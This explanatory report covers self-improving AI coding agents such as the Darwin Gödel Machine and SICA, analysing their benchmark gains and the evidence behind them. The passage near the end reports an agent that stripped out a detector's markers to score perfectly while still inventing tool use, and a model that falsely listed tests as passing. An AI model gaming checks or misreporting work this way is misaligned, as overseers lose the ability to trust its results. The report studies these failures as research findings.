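# Self-improving AI agents of 2025 and what they gained by changing their code, weights and memory

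## What it means for an agent to improve itself

A self-improving AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that uses the results of its own work to make lasting changes to itself, with the aim of doing later work better. People have written about machines that design better machines since the 1960s, and in 2025 several research groups built small working versions. Some of their agents rewrote their own code, others trained on material they had written, and others kept records of past attempts and drew on them later. Benchmark scores went up without new training examples from people. However, a higher score can mean several different things, and researchers call all of them "self-improvement".

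### The parts of an agent and where they can change

A language model on its own takes in text, returns text, and keeps nothing between one call and the next. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in ordinary software, the scaffold: the instructions (prompts) that go in with each call, tools such as a file editor, a memory, and the logic that decides what happens next. The model inside is the foundation model. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write the agent at time t as a pair,

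A(t) = (θ(t), Σ(t)),

where θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and Σ for the scaffold. A half-finished plan or the conversation so far falls outside the pair, because it disappears when the task ends. On their definition, self-improvement is a change to θ or Σ that outlasts the task and that the agent's own activity brought about. A chatbot that corrects a draft after a second look has not improved itself in this sense. Its next draft will have the same faults.

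An agent can make a lasting change to its code, its weights, or an experience buffer, which stores past attempts or lessons drawn from them. Ren and colleagues count memory as part of the scaffold, but this report treats it separately because a buffer can grow while the program that reads it stays the same. The loop is much the same in all three cases: propose a change, apply it, test the result, and keep or discard the change.

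A bug-fixing agent might have a search tool that shows only the first ten matches in a codebase. The agent finds in its failure logs that the relevant line often came after the tenth match, so it proposes a tool that groups all the matches by file and writes it into a copy of its own code. The copy then tries thirty bugs and fixes twelve. The original fixed nine, so the copy becomes the new version, with its weights unchanged.

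To change its weights, a model might write five solutions to each of 200 arithmetic problems. A short script compares each final number with an answer key and discards the wrong solutions. Further training on the rest (fine-tuning) produces new weights, and the script keeps them if accuracy rises on a different set of problems. Nobody can find out what changed by reading code, because the change is in the weights.

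An agent can improve by using a memory buffer, which requires neither new code nor training. For example, an agent that works in spreadsheets might fail a sorting task because the dates were in American month-first order, then write a note to check the date format first. The scaffold saves the note, adds it to the prompt the next time a task involves dates, and deletes it if the agent does no better on such tasks with the note than without it.

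Ren and colleagues describe changes to the weights as slower and more expensive but more stable, and changes to the scaffold as quicker and easier to undo. All of these changes need a verifier, which decides whether an attempt succeeded. The verifier can be a test suite, an answer key, a vote among answers or another model acting as judge. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) mapped 1,250 papers and concluded that researchers have demonstrated stronger improvement where the verifier is stronger. It ranks formal proof checkers as the strongest verifiers and a model's opinion of its own work as the weakest.

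### Good's argument and the Gödel machine

People care about this loop because of an argument the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes the passage along with two remarks that people often leave out when they retell it. Good said the machine would be the last invention people need ever make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

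Good's forecast failed, but that does not refute his argument. The argument's weak point is the step from better machines to an explosion, because each design may be harder to improve than the one before. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found research effort rising across a range of industries while research productivity fell. Progress can still speed up under those conditions if more researchers work in parallel or share their results better, so the outcome depends on whether research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of improvement. The argument also does not require a program that rewrites itself, because the feedback could run through a whole research effort made up of people, AI agents and automated tests, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out.

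Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave self-rewriting its strictest form: a program that may change any part of itself, but only after proving that the change helps. The machine starts with one routine for dealing with the outside world and another that searches for proofs. It also holds axioms that describe its hardware, its starting code, what its designers know about its environment, and its goal. The goal is typically the total reward r that it can expect between now and the end of its life at time T:

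u = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) ].

The proof searcher goes through pairs of candidate rewrites and attempted proofs, looking for a proof that running the rewrite gives a higher u than keeping the present code. When it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace all of the machine's code, including the proof searcher. Keeping the present code would also continue the search, which might find a better rewrite later, so the proof must show that switching now gives a higher u than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, the machine cannot get stuck on a change that is only locally good.

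Schmidhuber also describes the limits of his Gödel machine. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore rewrites that would help but whose benefit it cannot prove. A machine with limited time and memory must also ignore rewrites whose proofs it cannot find soon enough. Proofs are even harder to get for an agent built on a language model, since nobody knows how to write axioms from which to derive how a given model will behave with a new tool. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which sounds useful for a coding agent but may suit one setup and confuse the agent in another. The system it describes, named after Schmidhuber's, drops the proof and runs each changed agent on a benchmark. This made self-modification practical,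 but it also made the judgment of each change depend entirely on the benchmark's tasks, whereas a proof would cover everything that follows from the change.

### Checkable rewards, pass@k and two benchmarks

A search program can use test results to choose between versions of an agent's code. Training can also use them to change a model's weights, and the standard way of doing so is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes an answer, a program checks it, the reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, training maximises

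E[ verify(y, y\*) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y is the model's answer and y\* is the known correct answer. KL measures how far the model π has drifted from a reference model π_ref, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The method suits mathematics, code with unit tests, formal proofs and games. Its main hazard is that a wrong answer can pass the check, as when code exploits gaps in the tests. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *CPMobius* (2026) describes a variant that needs no answer key, in which the model answers the same question several times and the majority answer is treated as correct. This removes a human contribution, but a mistake the model makes most of the time then earns full reward.

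Researchers often report accuracy as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. An agent with an independent one-in-five chance of solving each problem on every attempt has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@5 of about 67%. A gain at pass@1 may therefore mean only that the agent now solves on the first try problems it could already solve within five.

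SWE-bench Verified is one of two coding benchmarks that come up repeatedly in work on self-improving agents. Its 500 tasks come from issues that users filed on GitHub against 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The agent gets the project's code and the text of the issue, edits the code, and passes if the unit tests then succeed. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the agent cannot see the tests, and that professional developers screened the tasks for clear descriptions and fair tests. The benchmark is convenient, but Zhang and colleagues think its tasks probably appear in the training data of current models.

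Paul Gauthier, the developer of the coding assistant Aider, created Polyglot. Its tasks span several programming languages, including C++, Rust and Python, and most require the agent to write a solution from scratch in a single file. Polyglot's public leaderboard reports pass@2 scores, for which the agent can see the test results once before trying again. This is easier than two blind attempts, so the scores are not directly comparable with pass@1 or with pass@k as defined above.

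### Four claims and the evidence each needs

Suppose an agent goes from 20% to 30% on a benchmark after a week of rewriting itself. Its developers might claim any of the following, in rising order of ambition:

1. The score rose.
2. It rose repeatedly.
3. The changed agent is better at improving itself than its predecessor was (recursive improvement).
4. The process accelerates, or has no end point (open-ended improvement).

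Which claim holds depends on the experiment, not on where the change is stored. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that neither weights, memory nor code corresponds to a fixed level of evidence. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, set out which experiment each kind of claim needs.

Showing that an agent's score really rose takes more than the score that guided the search. Suppose a loop tries 99 useless changes on a benchmark where chance moves each result by about three points (one standard deviation), and accepts a change whenever it beats the best score so far. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the loop will accept about four of these changes on average and report a gain of about 7.5 points, because it keeps the luckiest result. Real loops reuse the same tasks, so their errors are partly shared and this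 figure is only a reference point. A study should therefore compare the first and last agents, with the same budget for both, on held-out tasks that played no part in producing or selecting the improved agent. The grader for this comparison must also not miss the same errors as the grader that guided the search. To credit the loop with the gain, the study should also show that the same computing budget, used for something simpler such as extra attempts by the original agent, would not have done as well.

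Saying that an agent's performance "rose repeatedly" can mean that gains accumulated from round to round or that rerunning the whole procedure produces gains again. To show accumulation, researchers have to test each retained version on the same held-out tasks. To show repeatability, they have to rerun the entire loop from the same start at least twice and report how much the outcomes differ. Testing one finished agent five times measures the noise in the test but doesn't show whether the loop produced a good agent by luck.

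The recursive claim is harder to test, because the thing being improved and the thing doing the improving change together. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two agents that both score zero. Any improver would add 0.1 to agent A's score and 0.8 to agent B's, perhaps because B fails only due to a misspelt file name. If an early improver is given A and a later one is given B, the later one looks far better, although the two are equally good. An excellent improver can also look weak near the top of a benchmark, where there may be little left to gain.

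A swap test can separate the explanations. Researchers give the earlier and the later improver the same starting agent and the same budget, then compare what they produce on held-out tasks. The developers of MetaRSI did this with two copies of one released system. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. A more common experiment compares a run in which the improver may change with a run in which it stays frozen. This is a useful control, but it shows only whether letting the improver change helped over the whole run, not whether the later improver is better on equal terms. Researchers can also measure the work an improvement takes instead of the points it adds. *From Grind to Grasp* counts a gain as recursive if the successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources.

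Showing that self-improvement accelerates would require a series of swap tests in which the improver's advantage keeps growing, including the total cost in the comparison. Acceleration is separate from improving without end, since a process could continue forever in shrinking steps, or speed up for five rounds and stop. No finite experiment can show that improvement will never end. At most, a study can report that the agent was still making useful changes when the budget ran out, and a fixed benchmark is poorly suited even to that because scores can't exceed 100%.

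A system can meet one of the four claims without meeting all the earlier ones. A later improver may beat an earlier one in a swap test even if scores fluctuated in the original run. A loop whose improver never changes can also produce large, repeatable gains, and many useful systems work this way. There is much less published evidence for the later claims than for the first. Among 90 papers that describe their own system as recursive self-improvement, Chen and colleagues found that 60% tested on tasks unused for selection and 22% tested the results of two or more reruns. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, 4 ran a swap test at a matched budget. A language model did the first pass of coding the papers, and in a random sample that people checked, the first two shares were lower, at 45% and 14%.

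### What people still supply

EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, could rewrite its own rules for solving problems. Ren and colleagues recall an old criticism that its success depended heavily on the user, who acted as the verifier by interpreting the output and weeding out rules that led nowhere. The question of what people supplied applies to every later system as well.

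"No new human data" answers only a small part of that question, because it means only that nobody wrote new training examples for the run. The foundation model was still pretrained on an enormous amount of human text, including code and advice on how to write it, so a clever proposal from the agent may have come from that text. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) generalizes this into a proposed law that self-improvement loops create no capability and import every gain. That seems too strong unless "import" is defined very broadly, since programs given only the rules of chess and Go reached superhuman strength by playing against themselves.

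People also wrote the tasks and the tests. For SWE-bench Verified, people filed and fixed each GitHub issue, and hired developers checked that the tests were fair. People designed the search too, deciding which earlier version to build on, how many attempts to allow, what score is good enough, and when to stop. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, the agent cannot edit the rule for choosing which earlier version to build on.

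These contributions differ in importance, and the number of human-written examples is a poor guide to which matters most. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a self-improvement loop can use almost no human-written material and still get information from the world, provided it receives an independent signal of correctness. When a model writes a program and runs it, the interpreter's result doesn't depend on what the model predicted. Training on the model's own majority vote provides no such outside check, even though both methods could truthfully be reported as using no new human data.

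## How the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) uses unit tests as its outside check. It is a coding agent that fixes bugs in software. Because the agent is itself software, its developers could have it work on its own code like any other project. Zhang and colleagues, from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, released it in May 2025. They kept the foundation models frozen, so any gain had to come from the scaffold.

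The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a deliberately simple agent. The agent gets a single prompt and has two tools, a command line and a file editor that can only show or overwrite whole files. Running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solves 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks its developers gave it.

### One iteration, step by step

A run has 80 iterations, and each iteration produces one new agent. The program first picks a parent from the archive, which starts with the first agent alone and grows to hold every later version that can still edit code. It picks at random, but gives each agent a weight:

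w = σ(10 · (α − 0.5)) · 1 / (1 + n), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here α is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solved, and n is the number of its children that can edit code. The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. With a slope of 10 and a midpoint of 0.5, it climbs fastest around a score of 50%. An agent's chance of becoming the parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. For an archive of three agents, the sum works out like this:

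| Score | Working children | σ term | 1 / (1 + n) | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.047 | 1.0 | 0.047 | 7% |

Two of these agents are equally good, but the program picks the one with no children five times as often, which pushes the search towards agents it has not yet built on. The weak agent still has a small chance of being picked. If the first agent had ten working children, its weight would fall to 0.045, slightly below the weak agent's.

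The program then chooses what to improve. On Polyglot, it randomly picks one task that the parent failed. On SWE-bench, according to a reanalysis of the DGM's logs in Rong He's *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), it may instead choose one of three goals that the developers wrote in advance: to stop submitting empty patches, to cope with the randomness of the model's output, or to stop running out of room in the model's context. Two of these goals are available only if the parent has had that problem. Based on the probabilities in the reanalysis, the program picks a failed task between 42% and 75% of the time.

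The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a separate model, OpenAI's o1, to diagnose a parent agent's failed attempt at a benchmark task. o1 reads the parent's source code, the log of the attempt, the patch the parent submitted, and the benchmark's tests and their results. The prompt calls for one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, not a fix for that particular issue, and o1 describes it in the style of a GitHub issue. The parent receives only this description, without the record of the failure, and implements the change on a copy of its own code as it would for any other project.

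The Darwin Gödel Machine then tests the child in stages, because running 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350. The first 10 tasks check that the child can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140, for a total of 200.

A child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, even when it scores worse than its parent. The program discards the others. Keeping weak agents is meant to preserve features that may help only when combined with later ones. In the main SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents.

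### The scores and the edits behind them

After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then tested the first and best agents on all of Polyglot, where the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

On Polyglot, the first agent did equally well on the 50-task set and the full benchmark, so the small set was not unusually easy for it. The best agent did seven points worse on the full benchmark. Selecting among noisy scores should produce a drop like that, although improvements that happened to suit the 50 tasks could also have caused it. The gain on the full benchmark was still large, at 16.5 points.

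There is no such wider test for SWE-bench. The 50.0% comes from the same 200 tasks whose results guided the search, and 153 of them come from the web framework Django. The rest come from the documentation tool Sphinx and the astronomy library Astropy, so nine of the benchmark's 12 projects are not represented. Some of the 30-point gain may therefore be due to luck or a good fit to Django, though these are unlikely to explain most of it.

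The developers published every code change on the way to the best SWE-bench agent, and all of them are ordinary pieces of engineering:

1. The agent checks that its patch is not empty and changes more than test files. If the check fails, it tries again, up to three attempts in total.
2. The editor can show a chosen range of lines.
3. The editor can replace one exact piece of text, provided that the text occurs only once in the file.
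4. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the agent summarizes the older part and continues.
5. The agent aims for three candidate patches, runs the project's existing tests on each, and picks the best.
6. Each new attempt gets to see the earlier patches and their test results.

The best Polyglot agent ended up with a similar design. It makes up to three attempts, with a summary of earlier test results before each new one. Its editor also gained an undo function.

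How an agent builds a feature can matter as much as the idea. Two agents in the SWE-bench run tried to make the file editor more precise. One kept the old command, added options for line edits and word edits, and scored 23.3%. The other removed the command for overwriting an existing file and added exact text replacement instead. It scored 40.5%, and many later agents descend from it. A search that tries the same idea more than once therefore has an advantage over a developer who tries it only once.

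The fifth and sixth changes complicate the comparison with the first agent, because they let the new agent spend much more computation on each task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their better agents generally cost more to run. Their experiments lack an obvious control, which is to give the original agent three attempts per task and let it choose among them with the same tests. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from better tools and how much from extra attempts.

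OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that people built around the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. The DGM therefore started well below what the model could do in a good scaffold and ended level with one of the best public scaffolds of April 2025. Doing that without a human engineer is an achievement, but people already knew how to get this performance from the model.

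### What the 11-point gap can show

The results so far are evidence that the agent improved, but the system's name also implies that it gets better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues reason that editing the agent is a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also edit itself better. They tested this with a run in which the original agent made every edit, however good its descendants had become. They also ran two versions with a different way of choosing the parent.

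| Version | Who edits | Which agent becomes the parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | The parent itself | Any in the archive, by weight | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy selection | The parent itself | Always the best so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed improver | The original agent | Any in the archive, by weight | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | The parent itself | Always the latest that works | 23.0% | 14.0% |

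Only the fixed-improver run tests the effect of recursion. It uses the same starting agent, archive and selection rule as the full DGM, and differs only in which agent does the editing. The two runs' final scores differed by 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 points on Polyglot. They should have been about the same if the improver's own progress made no difference.

However, each SWE-bench figure comes from a single run. Even if both final agents took all 200 tasks and their errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about five points, so the 11-point difference is a little over two standard errors. That calculation covers only chance variation in the tasks, not in the search, which may find a good editing tool at iteration 10 in one run and never in another. On Polyglot, the developers ran the full DGM three times, with a mean score of 40.7% and a standard deviation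 of 2.3 points. This is good evidence that the DGM's gains are repeatable there, but they report no repeats of the fixed-improver run for comparison.

The full DGM run also cost more, at about $22,000 on SWE-bench compared with about $10,000 for the fixed-improver run. Both had 80 iterations, so the extra money probably went into testing. A child that cannot edit code is dropped after ten tasks, while a strong one goes on to 200 and often costs more per task. Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stalls. Their fixed-improver run did level off early, though nobody knows what it would have reached with another $12,000.

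Even if the gap is real, the comparison has another problem, because the two improvers were no longer working on the same agents after the first few iterations. Chen and colleagues use this control as their example of a comparison that cannot replace a swap test, and the DGM experiments include no swap test.

The other two controls change the search. One uses greedy selection, which still builds on good results and drops only the archive's variety. Zhang and colleagues chose it to imitate SICA, another coding agent that edits itself. By this comparison, variety adds about 10 points on SWE-bench, again from one run per version. The other control has no archive and scored 23.0%, against 50.0% for the full system. That 27-point gap is a less fair measure of the archive because the run also lacks selection. Each working child replaces its parent, whether it is better or worse, so a harmful edit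 stays in the code for everything that follows.

### What happened in individual edits

The developers also released the full logs of their experiments, and He used them to study what a single edit achieved. This can be tested neatly because the program randomly picks which failed task o1 reads about. If reading about a failure helps o1 aim the edit, the child should solve that task more often than it solves the other tasks the parent failed.

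Children solved the task whose failure o1 had diagnosed no more often than chance would predict. Across 145 edits in six runs, they solved it 12 times, against 16.4 expected by chance. In the SWE-bench run that led to the 50.0% score, they solved it in 0 of 23 cases, against 2.8 expected. The edits may still have been useful, because the prompt asked for general improvements, and an edit that helps with every failure equally would show no advantage on this test. But if the diagnosis had raised the repair rate by eight percentage points, the test would have had roughly a 90% chance of detecting it. The proposals suggest why the edits were poorly targeted. Early in the run, three different failures led to the same suggestion, to let the editor change a range of lines.

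A typical DGM edit on SWE-bench fixed about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six. The average gain was 1.1 points, with a spread of about seven points in either direction. Edits based on goals that people had written in advance did no better than edits based on o1's diagnoses.

Selection could explain how an agent rose from 20% to 50% through edits that achieved so little on average. He simulated the search using the DGM's own rules for choosing parents and edits whose true effect averaged zero but varied as much as the real ones. The median best score across 2,000 simulated runs was 51%. Some edits help a lot by chance, the program builds on those, and the gains add up. The simulation takes its settings from the same logs, so it shows that selection would be enough to produce the result but doesn't rule out other causes.

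The simulation also helps to judge the 11-point gap. In 90% of the simulated runs, the best score fell between 37% and 65% for the DGM and between 31% and 59% for the fixed improver. These ranges overlap so much that one run of each could easily have produced the opposite ranking. Still, the fixed improver's median was 44%, seven points below the DGM's, even though the simulated edits were equally good on average in both versions.

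Most of that difference seems to come from how often an edit leaves a working agent. About half of all attempts did so in the full DGM, compared with about a third with the fixed improver. The DGM's rate also rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second, while the fixed improver's fell from 42% to 23%. On Polyglot, the overall rates were 75% for the DGM and 23% for the fixed improver. The tools are a plausible cause, though the logs are not enough to confirm it. The original agent has to overwrite whole files, which is risky in a program that keeps growing, while its descendants can replace a few lines.

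Later agents break themselves less often, which is a modest kind of recursive improvement. It is limited, because a success rate of 43% can rise by a factor of at most 2.3. But He found no support for the more ambitious idea that better agents think of better edits. Edits by high-scoring parents gained no more than edits by low-scoring ones, and the average gain fell by about two points for every ten generations. Zhang and colleagues write of a path that "unfolds into endless innovation", but they leave open whether a longer run would continue to improve.

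### Transfer to other models and tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the improvements helped only the model used during the search. They ran the first and the best agent from each benchmark with other models, without editing the agents further.

| Benchmark | Model | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
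| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the bare scaffold, but gained over 40 points in the improved one. The scaffold's benefits are therefore not specific to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They may still be specific to Django, since these are the same 200 tasks as before.

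The Polyglot results, in the paper's appendix, are different. With either Claude model, the improved scaffold added little more than one point. The initial agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.0%, above the 30.7% that the whole search had achieved with o3-mini, so changing the model would have raised the score more than the search did. Zhang and colleagues conclude from these figures, too, that the improvements carry over between models. That seems too generous, because the Polyglot search may mostly have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models do not share.

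Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post announcing the work, calls the improvements "broadly transferable". The best support for this comes from testing each evolved agent on the benchmark it had not evolved on. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's 14.2% and almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The search had used no Polyglot tasks to produce it, so this held-out test shows that the agent improved at coding beyond SWE-bench. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the first agent's 20.0%. In another experiment, an agent evolved mainly on Polyglot's Python tasks did about as well in the other programming languages as one evolved on all of them.

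Later systems have far exceeded these scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites scores of 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot. That system runs on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the progress is due to a better search method.

### What people supplied, including the tests

The DGM needed no new human-written training examples because it did no training. People chose the models, wrote the first agent and its tools, set the selection formula and the thresholds for further testing, and decided to stop after 80 iterations. Zhang and colleagues say they kept the search rules fixed to save computation, and that an agent could in principle edit those rules too.

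Some of the human help was specific. The goals for SWE-bench listed known weaknesses of the agent. The prompt for o1 included a page of advice on building agents, such as keeping tools general enough for any repository and avoiding loops that might never end. Unchanged lines in the published edits show that the code already contained functions for running a project's existing tests and for deciding between tied solutions, which the best agent uses to choose between candidate patches. The agent contributed the idea of generating several patches and connecting these functions.

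When o1 diagnosed a failure, it had access to the benchmark's private tests, which the DGM's agents never had while working on a task. This is the most awkward part of the setup, because writing the answers into the agent's code would have been an easy way to raise the score. Zhang and colleagues say they read the logs and code changes and found no hard-coded solutions, and that such tricks would not have carried over to other models and benchmarks.

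The reply is convincing but incomplete. The logs contain stronger evidence for it. If answers had leaked through o1's proposals, child agents should have done especially well on the tasks o1 had just read about, and they did not. It is harder to rule out that o1 may have learned from the tests what kind of patch they tend to accept, and proposed tools that produce such patches. Those tools would help on the rest of SWE-bench but be of little use elsewhere. Running the best agent on projects that the search did not use would have shown how much this matters.

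### The agent that removed the detector's markers

The 50.0% result depends on tests that are hard to cheat. A smaller experiment tries the same search with a weaker verifier.

When its context grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and the tool's reply as ordinary text, without calling the tool. In one log it listed six Django tests as passing, although it had not run any. Sakana AI explains that the fake log became part of the context, and the model later treated it as evidence that its code worked.

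Zhang and colleagues ran a separate 150-iteration search to see whether the DGM could stop agents from inventing tool use. They scored each agent on three SWE-bench tasks, because an agent that invents tool use on one task will probably do so on others. An agent earned up to one point for a log without invented tool use. Once it had that point, it could earn up to two points if the model used tools in every call.

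To catch made-up tool runs, the scaffold wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitated the log would tend to copy the markers too, so a detector searched the model's own text for them. The developers told the agent not to change the markers. They also hid the detector's code from the agent while it edited itself, because they had seen more cheating when the code was visible.

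Agent 96 made real progress and scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls, and its lineage then tried several remedies, such as deleting a reported tool result from the text when no tool had run. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits to the original code. The second edit removed the markers the detector looked for and recorded tool calls in a different format. The model could no longer copy the markers from the log, so the detector found nothing, even though the model still tended to invent tool use.

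This is reward hacking, which does not require any intention to deceive. The search keeps edits that score well, and removing the markers scored better than any real remedy it found. The change was also easy to overlook, because a comment in the new code describes it as using a "structured format instead of text markers", which looks like routine tidying to anyone who doesn't know what the markers were for. The developers would have preferred agent 114 on its score alone, but they noticed the change because the archive keeps every edit and they read this one.

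## How SICA and the Huxley-Gödel Machine choose which version to build on

A system that edits its own code accumulates versions and has to decide which one to change next. The DGM picks at random from its archive, favoring agents that score well. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), released in April 2025, a month before the DGM, always builds on the best version so far. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) hoped that each gain in coding ability would help with later edits.

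### SICA: the best agent so far makes the next edit

In each iteration, SICA tests its newest agent on a set of benchmarks and stores the results. The best agent so far then reads through the archive of earlier versions, thinks of an improvement, and writes it into its own code. "Best" covers cost and speed as well as accuracy:

U = 0.5 · score + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, cost / $10)) + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, time / 300 s)).

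The score runs from 0 to 1, and hitting the five-minute limit halves U. Saving a dollar or 30 seconds per problem raises U as much as gaining five percentage points of accuracy.

SICA's first agent was more elaborate than the DGM's. It could hand work to sub-agents, and a separate model call checked every 30 seconds whether it was stuck, but it could edit a file only by overwriting the whole file. It ran mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used o3-mini for hard reasoning. The benchmarks included 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition-style programming problems. Two smaller benchmarks covered editing files and finding where a name is defined in a codebase. One run of 15 iterations cost about $7,000.

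| Iteration | SWE-bench | LiveCodeBench | File editing | Finding definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 65% | 82% | 35% |
| 4 | 38% | 54% | 88% | 31% |
| 9 | 47% | 61% | 88% | 40% |
| 13 | 27% | 61% | 86% | 40% |
| 14 | 53% | 67% | 94% | 34% |
| 15 | 51% | 71% | 91% | 40% |

The rise from 17% to 53% on SWE-bench is too large to be luck. But a score near 50% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about seven points, so the ranking of the top few agents is unreliable. The 53% may also be inflated, because it is the best of 16 results on the tasks that guided the search. The five-minute limit also held the first agent back. Robeyns and colleagues say that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing and lower costs, which would matter less under the usual SWE-bench conditions.

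SICA gained little where the model was already strong. Its LiveCodeBench score rose by only six points. In a separate run on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), scores hardly moved. On its own, o3-mini scores 87% and 79% on these benchmarks, while the full agent averaged 76%. The main agent often passed the question to o3-mini, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning steps SICA added disrupted the model's chain of thought.

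Always building on the best agent protects against bad edits. After the drop to 27% at iteration 13, the next agent reached 53%. However, when the first suggestions were poor, such as caching open files, later ones tended to be variations on them. The DGM experiments also suggest that always building on the best agent limits progress, since the greedy control that Zhang and colleagues modelled on SICA finished about 10 points behind the full system.

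### An agent's score and its descendants' scores

SICA and the DGM both assume that an agent with a high score is a good one to build on. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, checked this on finished searches by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. In SICA's search, the correlation was 0.444 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.274 on Polyglot. In the DGM's, it was 0.285 and 0.383, with agents weighted by how many tests they had taken. In each case, an agent's score accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in its best descendant's score.

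Some of this weakness may come from noisy measurement. Even if an agent's true ability predicted its descendants' scores perfectly, its score on a short test would predict them imperfectly. The cause hardly matters for choosing a parent, because the search can use only the measured score.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which the same group released in October 2025, judges an agent by its whole family. Biologists call an ancestor and all its descendants a clade, a term that Wang and colleagues take from Julian Huxley. They define an agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) as the score they would expect from the best member of its clade at the end of the search:

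CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) over all a′ in the final clade of a ].

Here U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves. The expectation averages over the ways the rest of the search could go, including which agents it picks and what edits they make. The formula assumes that the search can identify the best agent at the end. If it can't, the score of the agent it would pick replaces the maximum.

An agent can have a high CMP without being good at making improvements, despite the metric's name. Descendants inherit their ancestor's code, so those of a strong agent start from a high level even if every edit is mediocre. CMP combines this inheritance with skill at editing, which is reasonable for choosing a parent but cannot replace a swap test.

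### Estimating the value and sampling from it

Nobody can observe the end of a search in advance, so HGM estimates CMP from the tests it has already run. It adds up the passes and failures of the agent and all its existing descendants, and divides the passes by the total:

estimate(a) = passes in clade / (passes in clade + failures in clade).

To choose a parent, HGM uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between options whose value is uncertain. For each agent, it draws a random number from the distribution

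Beta(τ · (1 + passes in clade), τ · (1 + failures in clade)),

and the agent with the highest draw produces the next child. A Beta distribution lies between 0 and 1. Here its centre is close to the clade's pass rate, and it gets narrower as tests accumulate. An agent with few tests can therefore still win with a lucky draw, which gives the search a reason to explore it. The factor τ is the total budget divided by what remains, so it grows during the run and the choice becomes less random.

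Suppose two agents on separate branches have these results:

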